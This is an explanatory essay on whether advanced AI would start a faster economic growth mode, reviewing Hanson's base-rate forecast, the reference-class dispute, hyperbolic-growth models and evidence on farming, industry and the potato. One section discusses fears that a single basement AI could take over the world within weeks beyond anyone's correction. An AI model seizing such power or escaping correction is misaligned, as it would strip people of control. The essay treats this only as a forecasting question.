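# Will advanced AI start a faster mode of economic growth? Forecasting from the base rate of past transitions

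## Growth modes and the 2008 dispute about AI

The world economy has grown throughout recorded history, but at very different speeds. One common description divides the past into a few long periods, each with its own typical growth rate. The best-known breaks between them are the adoption of farming, from about 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. Since the 2000s, forecasters have asked whether AI that surpasses humans in general ability would bring another such break, after which the economy might double in months or weeks instead of about two decades. AI may instead prove a very important technology, as the printing press did, but leave the long-run growth rate roughly unchanged, an outcome with far more precedents.

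World product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University gave bananas, submarines and magazine articles as examples of this output in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum. World product was then about $50 trillion a year. The doubling time is how long world product takes to double. At a steady yearly growth rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), so world product doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in a little over two and a half years at 30%.

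A growth mode is a long period in which world product grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. For the farming era, Hanson used estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong to put the doubling time at about 900 years, which is growth of less than a tenth of 1% a year. A growth-mode transition is a lasting switch from one mode to a much faster one. In the Industrial Revolution, the doubling time fell to about 15 years over a few centuries. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, describes the same phases of growth before farming, after farming and after industry, but leaves open whether a new mode emerged or growth had been accelerating all along.

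In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. For a student's next essay, it might be the essays the student has already handed in. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. If the student finished nine of the last ten essays on the final day, the base rate of finishing on the final day is 90%. Someone who predicts from that record takes the outside view, while someone who predicts from the details of the new case, such as this essay's outline or the free weekend coming up, takes the inside view.

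Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated Hanson for years, retold some of the experiments behind this distinction in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, experimenters asked some people to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days early but completed them one day early. They remembered completing similar work one day early in the past, so their own experience would have given them a better forecast.

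### Hanson's outside view

On 20 June 2008 Hanson applied this lesson to the future of the world economy in a blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*. He used "singularity" to mean a growth-mode transition, though other writers used it for the arrival of superhuman machines. He began with Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 definitions of the inside and outside views, and complained that almost everything written on the subject took the inside view. He said authors imagined in detail how a singularity might come about and forgot how fast errors accumulate in a long chain of details. He proposed to see how far one could get with the historical record alone.

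He found perhaps four transitions in that record: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Most of the figures in the table come from the IEEE Spectrum article he published the same month, and the dates come from the post.

| Era | Began (years ago) | What grew | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | Brain size | About 30 million years | 16 |
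| Hunting and gathering | 2 million | Human population | About 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 10,000 | Population and output | About 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 200 | World product | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson based his forecast on two regularities in these numbers. Each economy grew much faster than the one before it, with farming about 250 times faster than hunting and industry about 60 times faster than farming. The eras also lasted for similar numbers of doublings. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, compared with nine for hunting and seven for farming, so Hanson concluded that the next transition was perhaps overdue. If the industrial era instead lasted 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth had, the transition would come around 2075. He expected it to take a few years at most, with little warning, and the new economy to double every week to every month.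 If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, measured in doublings rather than calendar years, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first visible departure from trend, and two years later it might have grown a million-fold.

That range of a week to a month is shorter than the stated ratios imply. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Hanson had also fitted a formal growth model to this history, which may explain the difference. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he gave a range of a few weeks to a few months, which matches the ratios. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because even an economy that doubles once a quarter grows sixteen-fold in a year.

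The thin record is a bigger difficulty. Only the transitions to farming and industry rest on anything like economic data, and the table switches from measuring brain size to population to the value of output. One reader with a background in evolutionary research suspected that the brain series simply followed the ancestors of humans, a lineage chosen in hindsight. Hanson acknowledged much of this. He called the earlier transitions very speculative, and wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the next singularity could be the third or the fifth, depending on how one counts. By 2022 he had changed his list to begin with natural selection, and instead of calling a transition overdue, he wrote that he expected one within about 150 years.

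### Why early adopters gained less each time

Some people worried that a single AI in somebody's basement might become powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. If so, it would matter enormously that the first such machine be "friendly", since nobody could correct it afterwards. Hanson also asked what the four cases implied about how much the first adopters of a new growth mode gain over everyone else.

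Hanson had laid out his evidence the day before, in *History of Transition Inequality* (2008). The inequality was huge for the first multicellular organisms, a lineage that was probably tiny at the outset but came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Early humans also displaced their rivals thoroughly, and everyone now alive descends from a population that at some points numbered a few thousand at most. The first farmers gained less. In Europe, Africa and Bali, 20 to 50% of the population after the change seems to have come from the incoming farmers, and the rest from locals who learned to farm in time. The gain from industry looks smaller still. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive in 2008 descended from them. He put their relative gain at less than a factor of 2.5, although half divided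 by 18% is about 2.8.

*Outside View of Singularity* offers three explanations for the decline. One assumes that the first movers keep their lead for some fixed fraction of a doubling time, until others find similar innovations. As doubling times have shrunk, that lead has spanned fewer generations in which one lineage can outbreed another. If a generation lasts 25 years, a doubling took about 10,000 generations among hunter-gatherers, 36 among farmers, and less than one in the industrial era.

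Another explanation is information sharing. When lineages can learn from each other, those who lack a new insight can copy it and survive, rather than being replaced by those who have it. Hanson's last explanation was interdependence, since it is harder to displace a partner you depend on than an independent rival. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, to which it was closely tied, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. As more of the world becomes interdependent, small groups should find it harder to displace others. Hanson therefore concluded that the next transition would bring moderate inequality and nothing like an AI built in a basement taking over the world.

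Hanson conceded that the argument about generations is sensitive to changes in how long a generation lasts. The concession is serious because, in IEEE Spectrum that same month, he expected people to build machine workers in much less time than it takes to raise and educate human ones, so even a brief lead could contain a great many machine generations. He regarded the trends towards shared information and interdependence as robust, but his readers challenged these too. One pointed out that a farm or a factory is easy to copy once people have seen it, while an AI's code can stay on its owner's server. Another thought that neither trend would matter to a basement AI that had no need to share information or rely on other thinkers. There was also a complaint that counting descendants captures little of the power people fear a first mover would have. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe had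 gained more in economic output than in population.

### Steven's reply

Hanson ended the post by warning that people who hear that outside views work better usually go on taking inside views. They justify this, he wrote, with reasons why the present case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom. He told his readers to expect such excuses about the next singularity too, and to keep "an open mind, but a wary open mind."

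One commenter, who went by Steven, turned the warning against Hanson. As another reader quoted him, he wrote that for each reason Hanson could give why transhuman AI (now usually called superintelligence) was special among historical events, he could give a reason why a growth-mode transition caused by such AI was "special among growth mode transitions." He added, "By throwing away enough information you can half-prove anything."

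Hanson compared the arrival of transhuman AI with four growth-mode transitions and inferred from them how fast the change would be and how unequal its results would be. But in making this comparison, he assumed that AI would cause a transition. Before anyone has seen its effect on growth, the arrival of transhuman AI belongs with major historical events such as the printing press and the world wars, most of which did not change the growth mode. A forecaster who uses that larger class gets a low probability of any transition, and so has no need to forecast how unequal its results would be.

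Hanson could avoid this result by arguing that AI differs from a printing press, for instance because it might do nearly all the work that people do. But that argument treats the present case as exceptional, and he had told his readers to distrust such arguments. If he can use one, so can someone who worries about the basement AI and argues that a transition driven by software differs from the spread of farming. Steven's complaint was that Hanson relied on the special features of AI to class it with past transitions, and then dismissed special features after he had done so. This complaint doesn't commit Steven to slow growth.

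Hanson did not dispute the argument's central premise, that most innovations leave the growth rate of their era unchanged. He had written as much in IEEE Spectrum, where he also said that no particular technology had had much effect on world product between 1950 and 2003. In a November 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he counted at most three bursts of mutually improving tools in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate. In 2022 he listed writing and computing among the innovations that looked large enough to change the growth rate but did not.

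He replied briefly that Steven was repeating inside viewers' standard argument against outside views, that such views neglect crucial information. This answers the sentence about throwing information away, but it does not explain how AI came to be in the class of transitions.

Another commenter's explanation was that the outside view starts from the sequence of past transitions, rather than from AI, and predicts that something will soon make the economy double every couple of weeks. The commenter argued that whatever does that must speed up virtually everything in human society, and that transhuman AI is the most plausible candidate, perhaps the only one. Hanson reasoned similarly in the IEEE Spectrum article. He found that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction were each too small a part of a rich economy to matter. Even radical nanotechnology would only lower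 the cost of manufacturers' capital, and manufacturing made up less than 10% of American output. Wages took about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so an innovation that replaced human labour could substantially affect the whole economy. In 2022 he still predicted another jump in growth, but wrote that he did not know what would cause it.

This defence avoids special pleading about AI in forecasting a transition, but it addresses a different question from Steven's. It concerns how likely AI is to be the cause if a transition happens, while Steven's larger class concerns how likely a transition is if transhuman AI arrives. The two probabilities can be very different. Smoking causes most cases of lung cancer, for example, but most smokers never develop it. The defence also relies on the claim that a transition is due soon, which depends on the counts of doublings in a handful of eras.

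The reader who had quoted Steven looked for a compromise. Of four routes to superintelligence, this reader thought three would fit Hanson's pattern: gradual enhancement of human minds, computer copies of human brains, and AI that improves itself slowly. Without other evidence, the reader therefore put the probability that Hanson was right at three quarters. The fourth route, AI that improves itself fast, was the exception because thinking would move from biology to silicon while intelligence began to redesign itself, and no earlier transition had combined two such changes. The three-quarters estimate assumes the four routes are equally likely, and the reader gave no argument for that.

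Hanson soon clarified that he had never meant outside views to override inside ones; he thought outside views deserved equal attention and seldom got it. Yudkowsky still objected. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* he called the underlying problem "reference class tennis" and showed how much the answer could depend on the choice of class. One blogger had classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had an alleged success rate of zero, while Hanson classed it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design, and conclude that anyone who expected business as usual would look absurdly cautious. He considered the student with the late essays a different case, because there the forecaster has many past cases that resemble each other as closely as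 they resemble the new one. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He thought the key issue was how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are.

### The forecasting question

Steven's objection makes the question conditional on people building AI that surpasses humans in general ability. If they do, how likely is it that world product will switch to a lasting and much faster growth mode? Much of the recent literature addresses a slightly different question. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, assessed the chance that world product would grow by more than 30% a year, which it called "explosive growth", at some point by 2100. That threshold is far lower than Hanson's forecast, and a short boom could cross it without a change of mode.

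Answering the conditional question first requires a test for what counts as a change of growth mode, since the base rate depends on it. Applying the test to the printing press, the world wars and other major events gives a count that can be turned into a starting probability. Only after that can one consider when the special features of a case justify departing from its base rate, which is the point Hanson and Steven disagreed on. For AI, the most important features are its capacity to replace human labour and to do research, and the weight given to them needs to be checked against the economic data so far.

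## Deciding what counts as a change of growth mode

Hanson took his list of eras from a statistical model he had built a decade before the 2008 dispute. The model divides history into separate growth modes, which a forecaster can count. Other economists have fitted a single accelerating curve to much the same figures, and in their view there are no separate modes. The choice between these readings and the dating of the two standard cases, farming and industry, both affect what a base rate for growth-mode transitions could mean.

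### Hanson's sum of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) starts from DeLong's estimates of world product. Nobody measured output in ancient times, so DeLong inferred it from population, using a simple relation between population growth and consumption per person. Hanson kept this series back to 10,000 BC. For earlier times he substituted two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people at 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points, with output measured in people living at subsistence level. For most of its length it is therefore a population series, and two points represent almost the whole of the hunting era.

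His simplest model is a sum of exponentials:

W(t) = c₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Here W is world product, each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each c is that mode's size at the starting date. For example, if a fortune grows at 1% a year and a penny grows at 10%, their sum grows at about 1% for generations, until what began as a penny becomes the larger part, and then at about 10%.

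Hanson fitted four such terms and reported an average error of 1.8%. Three of them look like hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 230,000, 860 and 15 years. The remaining term doubles every 58 years, dominates from 1730 to 1903, and matches no familiar era. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum switches too quickly to follow the slow arrival of industry. When he left it out, the fit became visibly worse.

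He therefore replaced the plus sign with a formula that economists use for things that can partly stand in for each other, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

In the formula, x is the old economy and y is the new one, and setting a to 1 gives their sum. A very large a gives an instant switch to whichever is bigger, and an a just above 0 gives a very gradual one. Hanson took a high value to mean that the new mode replaces the old, as when farmers and hunters competed for the same land. He took a low value to mean that the two help each other. For example, better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

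| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 150 times (over growth in animal brain size) | 8.9 | Unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times | More than 9.2 | 0.094 |

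This version uses only three terms and has an average error of 1.7%. The last row differs from the actual doubling time of the world economy, which Hanson put at roughly 15 years. He attributed the difference to the world still being in the middle of a long transition. In the CES formula, the growth rate of the whole is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and the weights shift as the new mode gains on the old. With Hanson's values, the weight on farming takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The weight on industry takes more than 400 years, and 2020 is the halfway point.

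Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode, which probably explains the range of a week to a month in Hanson's 2008 post. In his illustration of such a transition, growth in 2041 is 6% above its previous rate, which few people would notice. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

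The forecast depends heavily on which curve Hanson used. The plain sum, which fits almost as well, gives a next doubling time of about 18 days to four years. His estimates also changed. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he expected between one month and four years. The May 2000 revision of his paper has the two-week figures. In the December 2000 version (Hanson 2000), he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century and put its doubling time in "days, not years." Later, in *Testing My Growth Model* on his blog Overcoming Bias, he settled on a month or less.

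The date of the transition is even less certain. When Hanson counted doublings of output in the CES model, he got 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier era he compared with industry. A slightly different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The plain sum would have predicted 35-fold growth in world product over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version would have predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the takeover by industry in 2060. He concluded that the models estimate growth rates better than dates. The plain sum's success is less impressive because industrial growth was already well under way by 1900. Nobody has shown that a model of this kind, fitted to data from before the Industrial Revolution, would have predicted the Industrial Revolution.

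### Growth that accelerates all the time

The rival view has no modes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues proposed that the growth rate of the human population rises with the size of the population. Applied to the economy, their equation is:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

The constant s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes, as within one of Hanson's modes. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic: every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

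Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) gives a simple example where B is 1. A population of 100 million in AD 1 reaches 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the population becomes infinite by about 2000. Von Foerster's fit to real population figures put that point at Friday 13 November 2026, a date he chose mostly as a joke.

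The usual explanation for such acceleration is that larger populations have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at the same time. Better technology then supports more people, who have still more ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled this feedback formally. He estimated B at 1.22 from a million years of population figures ending in 1960, just before the worldwide fall in birth rates.

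In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman applied the equation to world product since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks at every moment, so that an early epidemic could delay all later growth. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the previous one, and the model's median date for infinite output is 2047. The laws of physics forbid infinite output, so Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and might either speed up greatly or collapse.

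Roodman also makes a theoretical argument. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists set the growth rate of some input, such as population or technology, from outside the model. Roodman instead let output feed back into technology, capital, population and skills, and found that steady growth then essentially never happens. In one simulation, he started the inputs other than population at 0.03107, and the economy stayed poor for good. In another, he started them at 0.03117, and the economy stayed almost flat for a very long time, then exploded around 1800. He had chosen the starting value to produce that date. One unchanging law can therefore produce what looks like an industrial revolution, so a sharp bend in the historical record doesn't prove that a new mode began.

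Roodman also noticed an odd implication of Hanson's sum of exponentials. Taken literally, it means that the growth processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but were too small to see. Hanson had suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would avoid this implication.

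Even the choice of graph can make one view look more natural. Roodman plotted output against the number of years left until 2050, with both on logarithmic scales, and the farming and industrial revolutions appeared as small deviations from a nearly straight line. Hanson plotted growth rates against the size of the economy and saw a series of steps.

### The Garfinkel–Roodman exchange

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tested the hyperbolic view's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1) from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel used several datasets, including archaeological ones that he believed economists had not analysed before, and found very little support for the claim. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence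 that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fit the evidence at least as well.

Garfinkel also found that most of the premodern data were extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Roodman's argument requires B to be above 0, but not to equal 1. Any positive value, including his own estimate of 0.55, makes growth accelerate to infinity in finite time, so evidence against strict proportionality does not refute most of the hyperbolic view. The mathematics is correct, but the early data are too weak to establish that B is positive. A regression on population estimates up to 1700 puts B between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, which includes the 0 of ordinary exponential growth.

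In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. Growth in those centuries appears faster than in the preceding 10,000 years, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 could change that. Christiano did not think this helped the case for separate modes. Three exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one accelerating curve, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. They also fit badly after 1500, when the data are best. He suspected that people took the three exponentials seriously mainly because of a folk belief that the two revolutions were abrupt, the same kind of guesswork Garfinkel had rejected in the population data.

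Christiano's point about parameters also weakens Hanson's comparison. Hanson reported an average error of 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004, and 1.8% for his sum of exponentials. But the sum has eight parameters, while a hyperbola of von Foerster's type has three. Both errors are also measured against DeLong's estimates, which could be off by much more.

Growth has recently fallen short of both curves. According to Roodman, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas with the values in Hanson's CES table it should have grown about 2.7-fold. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth over the last half-century as very far behind the hyperbolic trend. Roodman allowed that the slowdown might last, but in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he pointed out that earlier slowdowns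 had each ended in a burst of innovation.

If growth accelerated continuously, there were no separate transitions to count. "Two transitions in 10,000 years" would then describe only where historians drew lines, and there would be no waiting times between modes for Ege Erdil's later model to fit. A forecaster would have to count doublings of output instead, and ask how often growth was clearly faster after a doubling than before it. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate rises by about 46% per doubling, so it would take about six doublings to go from 3% growth a year to 30%. On this view, one should expect faster growth from the economy's size alone, and AI would be the way it comes about.

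A forecaster can also avoid choosing between the curves. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes an "ignorance perspective," which relies only on the fact that growth has become much faster over history. On this view, nobody fully understands why this happened, so forecasters should assign some probability to it happening again. The argument doesn't depend on ancient population figures, but it also doesn't specify how high that probability should be.

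### Did farming speed up growth?

Archaeologists don't need DeLong's series to test whether farming was a change of growth mode. Larger populations leave more radiocarbon-datable material, so the number of dated finds from a period roughly indicates how many people were alive. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, combined 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, corrected for the loss of older material over time, and fitted an exponential curve to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago.

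The people of Wyoming and Colorado were foragers throughout those years, and their numbers grew by 0.041% a year. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate. Estimates for Australia and for North America as a whole were similar, as was a world estimate that did not use radiocarbon. At 0.04% a year, a population doubles in about 1,700 years. In *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, a commentary in the same journal, Bettinger (2016) found the work compelling.

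This result poses a problem for Hanson's table. His hunting mode doubles every 224,000 years, or about 0.0003% growth a year. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado grew more than 100 times faster without farming. Growth must still have been slower than their 0.04% at some earlier time, because running that rate backwards from about a billion people in 1800 leaves only a few individuals 50,000 years ago, when the real population was larger. The radiocarbon evidence is therefore compatible with a large speed-up in prehistory, but it casts doubt on farming as the cause.

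Zahid and colleagues thought the global climate or human biology might have set the common rate. The climate had become warmer and more stable about 12,000 years ago, for foragers as well as farmers. Genetic evidence suggests that part of the difference between the two groups is older than farming. Leonardi, Barbujani and Manica (2017), in *An earlier revolution*, reconstructed population histories from the DNA of present-day groups in Africa and Asia. 20,000 years ago, the ancestors of food producers already had larger populations than the ancestors of foragers. The gap widened 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, around the time food production began or just before it.

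Other evidence suggests that farming did raise the birth rate. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a comparison of 200 cemeteries indicating that births rose quite abruptly after the change to farming. In the Levant, the estimated number of children per woman rose from 4.5 to 10. According to the theory in *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, populations at first grew by 1 to 2% a year, but then new diseases, poorer diets and heavier work raised deaths too, especially among infants, and growth stopped.

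Such a burst can't have lasted long, since growth of 1% a year multiplies a population about 20,000-fold in a thousand years. If the theory is right, farming mainly caused a one-time rise in the number of people the land could support (a level effect). A growth-mode transition requires a lasting rise in the rate of growth (a growth effect). The theory also fits the radiocarbon results, because a short burst would appear there as one of many fluctuations around the long-term rate.

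The radiocarbon results also call for caution. Christiano doubted that such dates could reveal changes in growth while people were changing how they lived and what they made, as they were when they took up farming. Small differences in birth rates also have a large effect on growth this slow. Zahid and colleagues calculated that 4.11 births per woman would sustain growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 would double it to 0.08%. Hanson's farming mode grows at slightly less than 0.08% a year, so the gap between his figure and their 0.04% amounts to about one extra child for every 25 women.

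### When did industrial growth begin?

The evidence for industry is much better, though its starting date is still in dispute. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, studied productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. By productivity they mean how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Their method relies on the fact that land was limited. If technology stays the same and more people work the same land, each additional worker adds less, and wages fall. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

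log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

The Black Death made it possible to estimate α, which measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. Repeated plagues cut England's population by half between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Wages then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels, so productivity could not have grown in the meantime. During the seventeenth century, wages rose above the level that the old relationship predicted for a population of that size.

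The economists estimated from this pattern that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. The later rate, about half a percent a year, seems low for an industrial revolution, partly because they separated productivity growth from the declining importance of land. Steam engines burned coal, so the energy supply no longer depended on the amount of land available. A 10% increase in land would have raised output by about 5% before industry, but by only about 3% in 1860.

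When Bouscasse and colleagues instead assumed that land remained as important as before, they estimated productivity growth after 1800 at 16% per decade, and the break looked much sharper. Output grew faster under either description, so the distinction matters less for forecasting world product than for explaining why growth changed. It matters for the explanation because removing a bottleneck can have a large effect even when productivity grows slowly.

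The date of the transition depends on what one measures. English productivity began to grow around 1600 and sped up around 1810. For the world as a whole, DeLong found large, sustained rises in living standards only after 1800, when the average person was at most twice as well off as in the year 1. Industry takes over in 1903 in one of Hanson's models and in 2020 in the other. Some of this spread arises because countries industrialised at different times and a world total blends them. Someone in England in 1700 would have had little chance of recognising the change, since productivity was rising by only about 2% a decade.

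None of this casts doubt on whether a transition took place, because errors in the ancient population figures are far too small to explain a fall in the doubling time from many centuries to about two decades.

### A test for a growth-mode transition

AI Impacts, a research group, has tested for sudden changes by checking whether the economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many years or less. By its figures, world product doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, and had never previously doubled in as few as 4,000. The test is good at detecting breaks from a smooth curve, because a hyperbolic curve would fail it unless B were above 2, well above Kremer's and Roodman's estimates. But a change that arrives in several steps also fails if no step is large enough, however fast the economy eventually grows. In deciding what counts as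 a change of growth mode, how much faster the economy ends up growing matters more than how abruptly the change arrived.

A suitable test therefore allows a gradual switch and sets conditions on the size, duration and reach of the change. For size, the long-run growth rate must rise at least fourfold, for example from 3% a year to about 12%. The exact factor is a convention borrowed from the test for sudden changes. It is far below the jumps in Hanson's table, so it shouldn't exclude a real transition, but it is high enough that a few decades of good growth won't qualify.

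The growth rate must also stay at least that high while output doubles three times. This excludes recoveries from war and one-time jumps in output, after which growth falls back. Three doublings take about 18 years at 12% growth and about eight years at 30%. Measuring duration in doublings applies the same standard to slow and fast economies.

Finally, the speed-up must appear in world output. Individual industries and countries often grow very quickly for a time. As Hanson observed, processes that grow faster than the economy around them almost always slow down when the size of that economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that the whole economy starts to grow as fast as it does.

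Industry meets all three conditions. Farming does too if DeLong's and Hanson's figures are roughly right, but the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado are a reason to doubt that farming caused the speed-up. Applying the test to a particular invention requires showing both that growth rose at about the same time and that the invention contributed to the rise. If growth has been hyperbolic all along, the economy will pass the test every few doublings even though the growth curve has no breaks.

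Forecasters who disagree about AI and growth may also have different outcomes in mind. The table compares several of these outcomes with growth of 3% a year.

| Outcome | Growth in one year | Doubling time | Speed compared with 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 3% | 3% | 23 years | Same |
| Smallest change that passes the test | 12% | 6 years | About 4 times |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | About 9 times |
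| Output doubles every month | About 4,000-fold | 1 month | About 280 times |
| Hanson's next mode, at 2.3 weeks | Almost 7 million-fold | 2.3 weeks | About 530 times |

The 12% in the second row is close to industry's final growth rate in Hanson's CES model, which is 11.6% a year (a doubling time of 6.3 years). In that model, an economy that reached 12% would only be completing the Industrial Revolution, so someone who accepts the model would need a higher threshold for a new mode.

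Explosive growth, at 30% a year, is about 60 times slower than the mode Hanson expected, in which the economy doubles every few weeks. An argument that AI could raise growth to 30% a year therefore gives little support to Hanson's forecast. The past speed-ups in Hanson's table were by factors of about 140 to 250, so a forecaster who relies on that record but expects only a ninefold speed-up needs a separate reason for the smaller number.

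## Why most major historical events left the growth rate unchanged

Hanson argued that if a few growth modes describe world product, then "only a handful" of the thousands of large changes in the world economy were fundamental. In his view, the others either mattered little for long-run growth or would have happened anyway, at about the same time and on about the same scale. His model assumes much of this conclusion, because a curve with three terms allows only three fundamental changes. But economic historians have measured the effects of several famous events without using his model, and they can explain in more detail why those events did not start a new growth mode.

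Many of the effects they found are large, but a large gain in output need not change the growth rate. Suppose an invention makes the world economy 20% more productive, once, and has no further effect. If T is the doubling time, the gain is worth this many years of ordinary growth:

years = T × log₂(1.2) ≈ 0.263 × T

The gain equals about 237 years of growth in an economy that doubles every 900 years, as Hanson's farming economy did, but only about six years of growth in one that doubles every 23 years. Historians might therefore treat the invention as a major event in the slow economy, while in the fast one it could easily go unnoticed in the statistics. In both economies, output then keeps growing at its old rate from a higher level.

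On the hyperbolic view, however, a larger economy also grows faster. With Roodman's B of 0.55, a 20% gain in output would raise the growth rate by only about a tenth, from 3% a year to 3.3%. An event would have to make the economy about 12 times larger to quadruple the growth rate in one step.

### The potato and the Black Death

The potato's effect was about as large as the one in the example. Europeans brought it from South America in the sixteenth century but distrusted it at first, partly because it belongs to the poisonous nightshade family, and farmers began to plant it widely only around 1700. In eighteenth-century England, an acre of potatoes yielded about three times as much food energy as an acre of wheat, barley or oats, and half an acre could feed a family of five. Farmers could also plant potatoes on land they would otherwise have left fallow, without giving up any grain.

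Nunn and Qian (2011), in *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization*, estimated how many people the crop added in the Old World, meaning the whole Eastern Hemisphere. Because a rising population might itself have driven people to adopt the potato, they compared 130 countries by how much land had the right soil and climate for it, rather than by whether they grew it. They tested whether countries with more of this land gained more people after 1700, relative to their earlier record. Before 1700, the amount of potato land made little difference to population change. Afterwards, it made more and more difference until 1900, when their data end. As a check, they repeated the test as if farmers had adopted the potato at three earlier dates, and found no effect each time.

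According to these data, the population of the Old World rose from about 600 million in 1700 to nearly 1.5 billion in 1900. Nunn and Qian estimated that it would have reached only about 1.2 billion without the potato. The potato accounts for 26% of the increase in the logarithm of population and about a third of the rise in the share of people living in cities.

Much of the best potato land lies in Europe, which grew quickly in these centuries for many other reasons, so the potato's effect is hard to isolate. *Potatoes a critical review* (2023), from the website of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, calls this the main problem with the study but judges the result robust. Nunn and Qian controlled for Atlantic trade, Protestantism, a history of Roman rule and other proposed causes of Europe's rise, and found similar effects when they compared countries within the same continent.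 Within France, soldiers from villages with good potato land were about half an inch taller after the crop arrived.

It is harder to show that the potato had only a level effect, and Nunn and Qian wrote that their results could not settle this. The effect was still increasing in 1900, perhaps because farmers were still adopting the crop or because a larger population had more new ideas and so grew faster. But their estimates limit how large a growth effect could have been. Over the two centuries, the population grew about 0.45% a year, and without the potato it would have grown about 0.33%. Even if the whole difference were a lasting change in the growth rate, the rate would have risen by a factor of less than 1.4, far short of the fourfold rise in the test for a transition.

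Economic theory also suggests a level effect for most of this period. When food is the main limit on population, a better crop lets more children survive, and the population grows until each person has about as little food as before. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, because farmers can switch each suitable field to potatoes only once. Thomas Malthus, the economist who made this theory famous, worried that the potato would produce a larger population that was just as poor.

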